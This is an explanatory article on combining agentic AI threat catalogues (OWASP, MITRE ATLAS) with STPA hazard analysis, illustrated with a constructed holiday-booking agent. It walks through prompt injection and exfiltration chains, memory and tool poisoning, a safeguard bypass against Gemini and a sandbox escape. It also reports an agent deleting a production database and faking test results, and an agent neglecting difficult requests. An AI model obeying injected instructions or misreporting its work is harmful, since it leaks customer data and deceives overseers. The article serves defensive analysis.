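# Using agentic AI threat catalogues in the hazard analysis of tool-using agents

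## What a threat catalogue lists and what a hazard analysis asks

A threat catalogue is a published list of ways to attack a certain kind of system. AI agents are language models that choose and carry out steps towards a goal by calling software tools. The best-known threat catalogues for them come from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, and MITRE, an American research organisation whose catalogue is called ATLAS. Hazard analysis is an older practice from safety engineering. Engineers start from outcomes that nobody wants, such as a death or a leak of customer records, and work back to the system's actions that could cause them.

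A team about to deploy an agent has reason to use both a threat catalogue and a hazard analysis. It can learn from the catalogue about attacks it would never have thought of. It can then use the hazard analysis to work out which of those attacks could do damage in its own system, and what could go wrong without an attacker. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers et al., 2026) states that practitioners lack systematic methods for getting from a catalogue to a hazard analysis. Much of the difficulty is that catalogues are organised by attack and hazard analyses by loss.

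### How a tool-using agent works

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which an agent works. The model plans and decides whether to call a tool, meaning a function or outside service such as email or a database. If it does, the surrounding software runs the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next, and the model decides again. The loop ends when the model gives an answer without calling another tool. Tool results often go into the same text as the user's request, so a single result can influence every later step.

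The example that follows is constructed, and so are all its details. A holiday-booking firm with 12,000 customers uses a "booking agent" to answer its support email. The agent has five tools:

- `read_inbox` fetches incoming support email.
- `query_customers` looks up customer records and their bookings.
- `update_booking` changes or cancels a booking.
- `issue_refund` pays money back.
- `send_email` sends a message to an address that the agent fills in.

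The booking agent also has long-term memory, so it can write a note while dealing with one customer and act on it weeks later while dealing with another. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide with 17 entries numbered T1 to T17, distinguishes long-term memory, which persists across sessions, from short-term memory, which lasts for one session. The firm has two safeguards. A manager approves every refund above €200, and the firm backs up the database every night.

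Anyone can write to a support address, and the model reads whatever they send. This makes indirect prompt injection possible, in which an agent reads content containing hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a test scenario in which a user asks an email assistant to check for urgent messages. A fake marketing email in the inbox contains instructions to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user gets a summary with no sign that anything is missing.

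In the public contest where Dziemian and colleagues ran such scenarios, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. Contestants could read the conversation beforehand and knew the exact tool call they had to provoke, so the researchers treat these rates as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, not as the frequency to expect in real use. Newer models do better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that in a test by Gray Swan, which hosted the contest, attackers succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. It also reports that they failed against Opus 5 in all 129 browser scenarios.

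Low success rates are less reassuring for a support inbox than they look, because the sender can keep trying and, as Doshi and colleagues point out, may need only one success. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found attempts on live websites, where hidden text was meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

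### Losses, hazards and the steps of STPA

Many older methods of hazard analysis look for components that fail. This works poorly for software, because a system can have an accident even when every component does what its designers specified. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing legs produced false sensor signals as they unfolded, which was normal for the legs. The software interpreted the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about AI models, which may operate exactly as their developers trained them and still lead to a hazard.

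System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is a method for systems of this sort. It has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what, with the actions each controller takes and the feedback it receives.
3. Find the unsafe actions.
4. Write causal scenarios, which are accounts of how each unsafe action could come about.

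A loss is an outcome that someone with a stake in the system wants to prevent. Doshi and colleagues have a handy way of finding losses for an agent: list the people it affects, ask what each of them values, and turn each value round. The booking firm values its money. Its customers value their privacy and, above all, the holiday. That gives three losses:

- **L1:** money lost.
- **L2:** personal data disclosed.
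- **L3:** customers left without the booking they paid for.

A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. The reason for keeping hazards apart from losses is control. The operators of a nuclear plant, in an example from Leveson and Thomas, cannot choose the wind that carries a radioactive release towards a town, but they can prevent the release. In the same way the booking firm has no say in what a stranger does with a customer's travel dates and home address. It does have a say in whether the stranger gets them. The booking agent has four hazards, each with a link to the losses it can cause:

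| Hazard | Losses | How the loss could follow |
|---|---|---|
| **H1:** data sent to someone not entitled to it | L2 | The recipient reads or sells it |
| **H2:** money paid without a valid claim | L1 | The recipient keeps it |
| **H3:** bookings changed or deleted without a valid request | L1, L3 | A family arrives at a full hotel, and the firm pays for another |
| **H4:** valid requests not acted on in time | L1, L3 | A change or cancellation misses the hotel's deadline |

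"The agent can read customer records" does not belong in the table. It could lead to L2, but the agent needs that access to do its job, and Leveson and Thomas reserve the word "hazard" for states that the system should never be in. "The agent reads a malicious email" does not belong there either, because it is a possible cause of H1, H2 or H3. A hazard is a condition that the system might get into for any reason, including a threat, which is something that somebody might do to the system.

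*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) contrasts the STPA definition of a hazard with a more traditional one, in which a hazard is a potential source of harm. By the traditional definition, the malicious email would be a hazard after all.

An unsafe action is one that leads to a hazard in some context. The context matters, since `issue_refund` is harmless when the customer has a claim and is H2 when he has none. An action can be unsafe in four ways, a list that Leveson and Thomas call provably complete:

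- **The controller does not take it.** A customer asks to move her trip by a week and the agent never calls `update_booking` (H4).
- **The controller takes it.** The agent calls `send_email` with one customer's itinerary and another customer's address (H1).
- **It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.** The agent pays a refund before the cancellation that would justify it has gone through (H2).
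- **It stops too soon or goes on too long.** This applies only to actions with a duration, like braking. The booking agent's tool calls start and finish at once, so here the row will mostly stay empty.

STPA is a worst-case method, so the analyst keeps an item on this list even when a safeguard exists. An analyst who crossed out wrongful refunds because a manager approves the large ones would miss that a hundred refunds of €190 could add up to €19,000 without the manager seeing any of them.

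Causal scenarios explain why an unsafe action might happen. Often the controller's process model, its representation of the thing it controls, is wrong, as when the lander's software registered a landing that had not happened. In other scenarios, the controller issues the correct action but it is not carried out correctly. For example, the agent calls `update_booking`, but the booking system times out and the customer's dates don't change. Newcomers tend to get stuck at this step. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, keeps the handbook's four steps and adds a more formal procedure for the last one.

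The results go into a hazard log, the record of each hazard with its causes, its controls and the evidence that the controls work.

### Sorting by attack and sorting by loss

In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) criticizes existing security taxonomies for sorting threats by type of attack, such as prompt injection or jailbreaking, and leaving out which component is vulnerable and over what timescale. Chu instead sorts threats by seven layers of the agent's architecture. This should help a defender find the vulnerable component, but it does not identify what the defender could lose.

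The OWASP guide's entry T2, Tool Misuse, covers attacks in which an agent abuses tools it has permission to use, and these attacks can cause very different losses. In one scenario, an attacker gets a booking system to reserve 500 seats instead of one, and the loss is money. In another, a customer service agent extracts high-value customer records and emails them out, so the loss is personal data. A third ends in a mass phishing campaign, whose victims may never have heard of the company that runs the agent. A single severity score for "tool misuse" would average the harm from a wrong booking with the harm from a data breach. Indirect prompt injection can lead to just as wide a range of losses. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the later rounds of the Gray Swan contest include injections aimed at data theft, data destruction, system compromise and unintended payments.

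An analyst who starts from a loss has the reverse problem. Suppose the booking firm wants to know how customer data might get out. The OWASP guide describes data leaving through tool misuse (T2), permissions that extend from one department's systems into another's (T3), a crafted tool result that alters the agent's goal (T6) and ambiguous commands to an email agent (T11). The guide has no entry for "disclosure", so the firm has to read the whole guide to find these routes.

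Some losses occur without an attack. Doshi and colleagues describe a calendar agent with three tools that list events, change events and send email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting and the user agrees. It then emails the colleagues about the change and discloses the appointment. Each tool worked as intended, and the user had approved the new meeting time but not the wording of the email.

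Threat catalogues also cover some failures that don't involve an attack. The OWASP guide has an entry for misaligned and deceptive behaviour (T7), which can arise without direct malicious input. It also describes how a Replit coding agent invented a fake database, deleted the real one and produced false test results to hide the failure. The account mentions no attacker, and the causes it gives include poor separation between test and production systems. But the guide lists this incident under supply chain attacks, where few people worried about accidental deletion would look.

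STPA already has a place for adversaries in its fourth step, where Leveson and Thomas add a security question: how could an adversary inject, spoof, tamper with, intercept or read the information that a controller depends on? Analysts can answer this only as well as their knowledge of attacks allows. An engineer who has spent her career on brakes and sensors may well not think of a false refund rule that somebody plants in an agent's memory and exploits two months later. Catalogue entries therefore belong in this step, as candidate causes.

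Some authors start from the threats instead. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* takes its 18 hazards from an existing threat model, and one of them is that the agent installs backdoors in code. This is reasonable where the agent itself is the suspected source of the threat. For the booking agent, the firm would probably miss H4, since requests go unanswered every day without anyone's malice. Van hamme and colleagues start from the impact on a company's assets, which is closer to a hazard analysis, and then use attack trees (diagrams that break an attacker's aim into steps) to estimate how likely each impact is. The calendar agent's email would not fit naturally into such a tree.

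One weakness of STPA is that its results depend on who does it. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) apply STPA to a coding agent inside an AI company and warn that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly identify different hazards. Another analyst might split H3 into changed bookings and deleted ones, or count the firm's reputation as a fourth loss. STPA makes these choices visible, so a colleague can dispute them. A catalogue can also help, because an entry that fits none of the listed hazards is a reason to review the list.

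### The order of work

The analyst first draws a diagram of the booking agent's tools, memory and manager, and the information that passes between them, because without it she can't tell where an attack enters or which action it corrupts. Next she maps each catalogue entry to the unsafe actions it could cause, and through them to hazards H1–H4 and losses L1–L3. Then she works backwards from each loss to its possible causes, to catch any that the catalogue doesn't list. She rates the rows after that, when each describes a specific action and its reach rather than a family of attacks. She compares the rated rows with documented incidents, which may show that a scenario she thought far-fetched has already happened. Finally, she closes a hazard in the log when she has evidence that it is adequately controlled.

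## OWASP's agentic threat guidance and how to read its entries

OWASP released its threat guide on 17 February 2025 with 15 entries, T1 to T15. Version 1.1, released in December 2025, added two more. T16 covers abuse of the protocols that agents use to call tools and exchange messages with each other. T17 covers compromised third-party components, such as models and software libraries. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes version 1.1 as a minor update "synchronised" with the agentic Top 10, a shorter list that OWASP launched at the same time.

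The updated guide still has a passage explaining why there is no separate supply chain threat, although the table a few pages later lists one as T17. An analyst who copies entries into a hazard log should therefore record the version as well as the T number.

The guide covers only threats that are new, or work differently, because the software is an agent. For ordinary software flaws and general weaknesses of language models, OWASP refers readers to other catalogues, including ATLAS. If the booking firm's database had a badly protected interface, the firm would need one of those other catalogues to find the problem. OWASP also doesn't tie the guide to a particular threat modelling method, partly because such methods can put newcomers off. This makes the entries easier to use in STPA.

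### The parts of an entry

The text on each threat is in several parts of the guide. For T1, Memory Poisoning, they are:

- **The threat table** has a short description and a list of mitigations, such as checking what goes into memory and keeping sessions separate.
- **The taxonomy navigator** has a longer description and between two and six attack scenarios. In one T1 scenario, an attacker repeats a false pricing rule until a travel agent's memory records chartered flights as free. For many threats there is also a link to OWASP's separate Top 10 for language-model applications.
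- **A playbook** groups measures into prevention, response and detection. The one for T1 includes recording the source of each memory and restoring an earlier version after an attack.
- **The example threat models** apply the entry to a particular system.

The guide's 66 scenarios are its most useful part for a hazard analysis, because most of them describe both an action and its result. The guide has no severity or likelihood ratings and doesn't link its entries to losses.

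The guidance gives example threat models for an enterprise copilot (an assistant with access to a worker's email, files and company systems), an agent that monitors smart-home cameras, and an agent that processes employees' expense claims. They use 11, 10 and 9 entries respectively. T1 appears in all three, with different results. The copilot leaks data every time its user talks to it, the camera agent learns to ignore break-ins, and the expense agent comes to accept fraudulent claims as normal. The booking agent reads email and customer records like the copilot and pays out money like the expense agent, so the firm could start from those two models. It would have to add T4 (Resource Overload) and T5 (Cascading Hallucination Attacks), which appear only in the camera model.

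The mitigations need more care because they can conflict. The playbook for tool misuse recommends explicit user approval for tool calls with a financial function. In a support inbox, the manager would have to give that approval, since customers shouldn't approve their own refunds. She would then have to review every refund, even those for €5. T10, Overwhelming Human in the Loop, covers reviewers who get so many requests that they stop checking them properly, and its playbook recommends automating low-risk approvals. The firm already does this with its €200 limit, which is how a run of €190 refunds could get past the manager. The analyst should test each mitigation against the hazards in her own system before relying on it.

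### Six questions for choosing entries

The navigator has six questions about an agent's design. A "yes" to any of them brings in a group of entries.

| Question | Entries | Booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Does it decide its own steps? | T6, T7, T8 | Yes |
| Does it rely on stored memory? | T1, T5 | Yes |
| Does it act through tools? | T2, T3, T4, T11, T16, T17 | Yes |
| Does it rely on authentication? | T9 | Yes, to tell a customer from a stranger |
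| Does it need people to take part? | T10, T15 | Yes, the manager approves large refunds |
| Does it consist of several agents? | T12, T13, T14 | No |

The questions leave 14 of the 17 entries for the booking agent, so they save the firm little reading. None of the questions is about what the tools can do, so the third would give the same six entries for an agent that can only read a calendar and an agent that can empty a bank account.

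It is safer to read an entry's scenarios before dropping it from the list than to judge it by its title. T11, for instance, is called Unexpected RCE and Code Attacks (RCE is remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's machine). The title looks irrelevant to the booking agent, which doesn't write or run code. But T11 also includes the scenario with the ambiguous commands to an email agent, and such commands could turn up in a support inbox.

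### The agentic Top 10

OWASP published its agentic Top 10 on 9 December 2025 and presents it as a selection of the most critical risks, developed with more than 100 experts (OWASP, 2025). The entries are numbered ASI01 to ASI10, where ASI stands for OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative. The descriptions below follow *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by one of the project's leaders.

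| Entry | What goes wrong | Closest threats |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Text that the agent reads replaces its goal with an attacker's | T6 |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses permitted tools in a harmful way | T2 |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with more authority than it should have | T3, T9 |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An outside component changes the agent's behaviour | T17 |
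| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs harmful code | T11 |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False content steers the agent in later tasks | T1 |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges, alters or replays messages between agents | T12, T16 |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through linked agents and grows | T5, T8 |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve something harmful because they trust the agent | T15 |
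| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | T7, T13 |

The pairing for ASI08 comes from OWASP, as quoted by the security company Adversa AI. The other nine pairings come from comparing the definitions in the two lists, so a team that needs official codes for an audit should copy them from the Top 10 document.

Four threats have no entry of their own in the Top 10:

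- **T4, Resource Overload.** An attacker could use up the booking agent's quota of calls to an outside service, and valid requests would then go unanswered (H4).
- **T8, Repudiation and Untraceability.** This is the lack of records showing what an agent did and why. OWASP's mapping places it under ASI08, which according to Adversa AI concerns the spread of faults and not their origin. A single agent with poor logs has the same problem even if nothing spreads.
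- **T10, Overwhelming Human in the Loop.** ASI09 is the nearest entry, but it concerns people who trust the agent too much. A manager with 300 approvals waiting may not trust it at all and still click through them.
- **T14, Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems.** Parts of it fit ASI03 and ASI07. The booking agent works alone, so the gap doesn't affect it.

The Top 10 is therefore useful for deciding what to read first, though it is a poor guide to what to leave out. Sotiropoulos shortens it further for particular kinds of agent. For a single agent that a company builds itself, he suggests focusing on ASI01, ASI02, ASI03, ASI05, ASI06, ASI09 and ASI10. The omission of ASI04 is surprising, because most companies that build an agent still get the model and much of the software from someone else.

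In late November 2026, OWASP's page for the agentic Top 10 still listed the December 2025 edition, alongside much newer publications. The Top 10 for language-model applications has a 2026 edition, which OWASP dates to 3 August. The threat guide cites entries from the 2025 edition by number (for example, LLM03:2025 for supply chain), so an analyst following those references should use the 2025 list. OWASP's *Agentic Security Initiative* page also has a report on the state of agentic security and governance, and a table that maps the agentic Top 10 to the requirements of AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents.

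### Sorting entries by kind

After listing the entries, the analyst first sorts them by kind. OWASP calls all 17 entries threats, but they describe different kinds of things, and each kind belongs in a different part of the hazard analysis.

| Kind | Entry | Example for the booking agent | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | T1 | Someone plants a false refund rule in the agent's memory | Step 4, as a cause in a causal scenario |
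| Weak permission scheme | T3 | `query_customers` returns any customer's record, whoever is asking | Step 2, marked on the control structure |
| Behaviour with no attacker | T7 | The agent closes difficult requests unanswered to keep the inbox short | Step 3, as an unsafe action |
| Missing evidence | T8 | No record shows which email led to a refund | The hazard log, as a gap in the evidence |

A simple test is to remove the attacker from the description and see whether anything is still wrong. Without an attacker, nobody plants the false refund rule, but `query_customers` still returns everyone's records, the agent still neglects difficult requests, and the firm still can't explain its refunds.

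Where the analyst records an entry affects which controls she looks for. If she recorded the weak permissions only as part of an attack, she would probably look for ways to stop the attacker. But the same permissions also let a mistake by the agent do damage, as when it confuses two customers with the same surname and emails one of them the other's itinerary (H1). Limiting each lookup to the customer who wrote in would help in both cases. The neglected requests need a different control, because those emails are genuine and a filter for malicious ones would let them all through.

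Unlike the other three kinds, missing evidence, such as an absent log, causes no loss directly. If the analyst rated it like an attack, it would get a low score and drop to the bottom of her list. But the firm needs such records to show that its controls on H1, H2 and H3 work, so she should attach the gap to each of those hazards.

On a first pass, 14 of the 17 entries are attacks, and the other three, T3, T7 and T8, are each the only example of their kind. This is natural for a list written by security specialists, but a team that crosses out one of those three could leave a whole kind of problem out of its analysis.

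The attack entries also overlap a good deal. Suppose a stranger's email gets the booking agent to send out customer records. This is T6 because the attacker has changed the agent's goal, and T2 because the agent has misused a permitted tool. If the message goes out in an employee's name, it also resembles a scenario under T9, and if the agent saves the instruction for later, it is also T1. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes such entries as links in a chain, where a hijacked goal leads to tool misuse and then to cascading failures. The analyst can write one causal scenario for the whole chain and list all the codes beside it, so that one email isn't treated as four separate problems.

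### Entries that fit more than one kind

T7, Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors, is the hardest entry to classify because OWASP defines it in two ways. In the threat table, it arises when agents develop misaligned strategies "without direct malicious input". In the navigator, it occurs when attackers exploit prompt injection or the agent's tendency to bypass constraints. The example models cover both cases. The camera agent approves suspicious access requests to avoid annoying its users, with no attacker involved. The copilot follows an attacker's hidden instructions to email data out while giving its user a good summary.

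The analyst should split T7 into two rows. In the first, the booking agent neglects difficult requests of its own accord. In the second, a malicious email makes it leak data and conceal the leak from the firm. The second row describes an attack, so it goes into step 4 with the other attacks. If both shared a row, the firm might add an email filter, mark T7 as dealt with, and do nothing about the neglected requests.

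T8 also covers two different problems. The threat table describes it as a lack of logging, which leaves evidence missing. The example threat models describe attacks on the records themselves. In the camera model, an attacker erases the logs, and in the expense model, an attacker uses prompt injection to make a logging agent remove fraudulent transactions. Better logging fixes the missing evidence, but it won't stop attacks on the records if the agent can edit the logs.

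The title of T5, Cascading Hallucination Attacks, is misleading. Most of the guide's text on it concerns attackers who plant false information, but elsewhere OWASP describes an agent that produces a falsehood itself and then reinforces it through its memory. The booking agent might invent a hotel's cancellation deadline, save it as a note and apply it to every later guest. An analyst who took "attacks" literally would miss this case, which could easily be the more common one.

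Real incidents are no easier to classify. The guide lists the Replit deletion under supply chain attacks, but Sotiropoulos and colleagues use it as their example of ASI10, Rogue Agents. That fits better, since the guide's account mentions no compromised supplier. They also disagree with the guide about Amazon Q, a coding assistant, after an attacker inserted a destructive prompt into its source code. The guide lists this incident as a supply chain attack, while their post lists it as tool misuse (ASI02). Both labels are defensible, because "supply chain attack" describes how the attacker got in and "tool misuse" describes what the attacker intended the agent to do next.

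An analyst who searches for past incidents by OWASP code will therefore miss some. She can keep the code as a reference, but she should read the account of each incident and classify it herself.

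## Agent techniques in MITRE ATLAS

OWASP's guide describes most attacks in two or three sentences. ATLAS divides attacks into ordered steps and records how good the evidence is for each step. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, and many ATLAS entries link to their ATT&CK equivalents.

### How ATLAS is built

The catalogue has four main parts:

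- **Tactics** are the purposes an attacker has along the way, such as getting in or avoiding detection.
- **Techniques** are ways of achieving a tactic. Some have sub-techniques, which describe variants.
- **Mitigations** are countermeasures, each with links to the techniques it works against.
- **Case studies** describe one attack as a chain of techniques and give the tactic that each step served.

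ATLAS technique numbers have four digits and don't correspond to OWASP's. For example, T0080 in ATLAS is context poisoning, while T8 in the OWASP guide is untraceability.

The July 2026 release of MITRE ATLAS (2026) has 16 tactics. The first few cover preparing an attack and getting access. The middle ones include running malicious instructions, keeping access, gaining permissions, avoiding detection, stealing passwords, exploring the system and collecting data. The last two are Exfiltration (stealing the data) and Impact (disrupting, corrupting or destroying the victim's systems and data).

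Each technique also has a maturity label, which MITRE introduced in October 2025. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

"Realized" doesn't mean that anyone suffered a loss. For example, MITRE ATLAS classes the attack on Amazon Q as an incident. The malicious code reached users, but according to Amazon it failed to run because of a syntax error.

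### The agent techniques

The October 2025 release added seven techniques for agents and seven sub-techniques. MITRE developed them with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents.

| Technique | Tactic | Example for the booking agent | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0080 AI Agent Context Poisoning (memory, thread) | Persistence | Someone plants a false refund rule in its notes | Demonstrated |
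| T0081 Modify AI Agent Configuration | Persistence, Defense Evasion | Someone switches off the manager's approval in its settings | Demonstrated |
| T0082 RAG Credential Harvesting | Credential Access | None, unless the firm lets it search internal documents | Demonstrated |
| T0083 Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | Credential Access | Someone finds the database password in its settings | Demonstrated |
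| T0084 Discover AI Agent Configuration (knowledge, tools, triggers) | Discovery | A stranger emails to ask what tools it has | Demonstrated |
| T0085 Data from AI Services (document stores, tools) | Collection | It looks up customer records for a stranger | Demonstrated |
| T0086 Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Exfiltration | It emails the records to the stranger | Realized |

RAG in T0082 stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of documents and adds what it finds to the text the model reads. The two forms of T0080 differ in how long they last. *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, an entry in D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, distinguishes instructions that an attacker inserts into an agent's memory from those that stay in one conversation thread.

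MITRE has added to the list quickly since then. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases and credit Secure AI, a project MITRE runs with companies such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase, with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques.

Escape to Host (T0105), added in January 2026, is a technique in which an attacker breaks out of the isolated environment where software runs and reaches the machine underneath. MITRE ATLAS describes an exercise against OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people run on their own computers. Researchers changed the agent's settings to turn off user confirmation, escaped its container, and ran commands on the host machine. ATLAS tags the technique "Enterprise" and not "Agentic AI", so an analyst who filters by the "Agentic AI" tag will miss it.

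AI Agent Tool Poisoning (T0110) followed in March, and in July MITRE split it into three sub-techniques with different maturity labels:

- **Definition and Instructions (Demonstrated).** The attacker hides instructions in the description that the model reads to learn what a tool does.
- **Implementation (Realized).** The tool's code does something extra. A poisoned email tool might send the right message to the right person and silently copy in the attacker.
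- **Runtime Response (Feasible).** The tool returns a result that contains instructions for the model.

Applying the parent entry's Realized label to all three would overstate the evidence for two of them. The three also need different causal scenarios. If the booking firm installed the poisoned email tool, the agent could call `send_email` correctly every time and H1 (data sent to someone not entitled to it) would still occur. This is the STPA case in which a controller issues the right action and something else carries it out wrongly. Making the model better at spotting malicious instructions would not prevent this.

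ATLAS sorts techniques by the attacker's purpose, so one poisoned tool can appear in several entries. Publishing the tool is T0115.002, under Resource Development, and having it installed in the victim's system is T0110, under Persistence. MITRE D3FEND's *Poisoned AI Agent Tool* lists a third entry, T0011.002, for when the victim invokes the tool. As with overlapping OWASP entries, one causal scenario can cover all three.

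The analyst should record each technique's name as well as its number, because a cross-reference can give the wrong number. In the July data, the entry on using stolen session cookies cites T0103 for how attackers steal them, but T0103 is Deploy AI Agent, and cookie theft is T0113.

### An attack on a customer service agent

Case study CS0037 in MITRE ATLAS involves an agent very similar to the booking agent. In June 2025, researchers from Zenity attacked a customer service agent that they had built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and modelled on one from the consultancy McKinsey. The agent reads a support inbox, looks up the customer's history and emails a suitable consultant. The attack has 14 steps, numbered S00 to S13.

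| Step | Tactic | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| S00 | Reconnaissance | The researchers looked for a support address and for signs of AI in its automatic replies |
| S01 | Resource Development | They wrote an email telling any agent that read it to reply to an address they chose |
| S02 | Initial Access | They sent the email |
| S03 | Execution | A reply arrived at the chosen address |
| S04–S05 | Discovery | They inferred that incoming email triggered the agent and that it could send email |
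| S06–S07 | AI Model Access, Execution | They sent more emails to find out what else it could reach |
| S08–S09 | Discovery | They learned of a file of customer account owners and a tool that read customer records |
| S10 | Resource Development | They wrote an email that put all of this to use |
| S11–S12 | Collection | The agent retrieved the whole file and every customer record |
| S13 | Exfiltration | The agent emailed the data to the researchers |

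The researchers mostly learn and prepare until S11, when the agent starts making the tool calls that do the damage. For the booking agent, these would be `query_customers` for all 12,000 customers, then `send_email` with the results. The second call is H1. The first is also unsafe, because no single customer's request needs everyone's records, and once they are in the text the model reads, any later email could disclose them.

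S03 is a harder case because the agent has already obeyed a stranger, but its reply contains no customer data, so S03 doesn't lead directly to any of the four hazards. It does show that the email tool accepts any address the agent fills in, which is the weakness S13 exploits.

In the hazard analysis, S11 to S13 belong in step 3 as unsafe actions, and S00 to S10 belong in step 4 because they help explain how those actions came about. S00 to S10 are also chances to stop the attack. For example, the firm has some warning if an agent replies to an unfamiliar address and then gets several emails asking about its tools.

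Comparing chains can show which controls are worth having. Allowing the agent to reply only to the address an email came from would have stopped the reply at S03. In another exercise (CS0039), researchers at Cato Networks submitted a support ticket with hidden instructions. When a support engineer used an AI model to help resolve it, the model collected details of other tickets and posted them as a reply to the researchers' ticket. A rule about addresses wouldn't have helped there, because the data went back to the people who had submitted the ticket. Limiting what the agent can look up would have helped in both cases.

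*MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how a MITRE team mapped OpenClaw incidents to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on.

Microsoft fixed the problem that Zenity found, and the researchers' prompts no longer work. MITRE ATLAS warns that others may.

### Which tactics come near to losses

Fourteen of the 16 tactics describe steps an attacker takes towards a goal. An attacker who has achieved Initial Access or Discovery hasn't yet caused the booking firm or its customers any loss. Only Exfiltration and Impact come close to describing losses, and they do so from the attacker's side. The Exfiltration entry in MITRE ATLAS gives two reasons for stealing data, its value as intellectual property and its use in later attacks, but doesn't mention the people whose addresses and travel dates are in the data.

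Still, the two tactics give the analyst somewhere to start:

- **L1 (money lost)** fits the financial form of External Harms (T0048), under Impact.
- **L2 (personal data disclosed)** fits T0086, under Exfiltration.
- **L3 (customers left without their booking)** partly fits Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0101), under Impact. That covers deleted bookings, though hardly a booking moved to the wrong week.

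An analyst who read only those two columns would miss AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0053), the technique closest to most of the unsafe actions in her analysis. T0053 is the general technique of getting an agent to use its tools, and ATLAS lists it under the earlier tactics of Execution, Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement. A stranger who persuades the booking agent to call `issue_refund` is using T0053.

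### ATLAS and OWASP compared

OWASP's guide is a better place to begin than MITRE ATLAS. Its titles and scenarios are easier for someone outside security to follow, and it covers some failures that involve no attacker. All 16 tactic descriptions in ATLAS begin with "The adversary is", but neither the booking agent that neglects difficult requests nor the calendar agent that disclosed a medical appointment involves an adversary.

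ATLAS is more useful once the analyst has a threat in mind and wants to know how it would unfold, or how an attacker might get around a control. Google's Gemini, for instance, had a safeguard that stopped it from using certain tools in the same turn as it read untrusted content. In a February 2024 exercise (CS0038), a researcher got past this with an email that told Gemini to wait for the user's next message. A firm planning a similar safeguard for refunds would know to test it over more than one turn.

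Most of the evidence in ATLAS comes from researchers. Of the 43 case studies numbered CS0025 to CS0067, 32 are exercises and 11 are incidents. Only two of those incidents targeted tool-using agents. One involved Amazon Q, and the other involved a poisoned email tool that passed itself off as the work of the email company Postmark and copied every message to an attacker. Neither involved an outsider's email or web page taking over a company's agent, which is the attack the booking firm has most reason to fear. The case studies show that this attack works on realistic systems, but not how often anyone tries it.

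### A score for coverage

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, scored 16 security frameworks against a list of 193 threats. OWASP's agentic guidance scored highest, at 65.3%, ahead of ATLAS.

To make the list, the researchers first wrote a long technical description of how multi-agent systems work. They used a generative AI model to find threats to each part, which produced about 1,700 candidates. An expert with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed them. The final list has 193 main items in nine categories, such as data leakage and memory poisoning. The researchers scored each framework on every item using a three-point scale.

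OWASP's 65.3% may be its average score on a scale from 1 to 3, divided by 3, rather than the share of threats it covers. That would be consistent with Nguyen and colleagues' statement that no framework covers a majority of any single category. OWASP's average would then be 1.96, just under their expected minimum of 2, and a framework that missed every threat on the list would still score 33%.

The list also limits what the score can show. The researchers looked for threats that set multi-agent systems apart from single models, but the booking agent works alone. Some items overlap. Two of them concern on-screen suggestions that run tools invisibly, so a framework that omits this threat loses points twice. The average also gives a hijacked keyboard shortcut on an approval screen the same weight as a reviewer who approves everything out of fatigue, although the second seems far more likely to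 cost the booking firm money.

The score also does not measure whether a framework helps anyone find unsafe actions. The booking firm could roughly test this by giving one analyst the OWASP guide and another ATLAS, then comparing the unsafe actions each finds for the same five tools.

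## Drawing the agent: architecture layers or control loops

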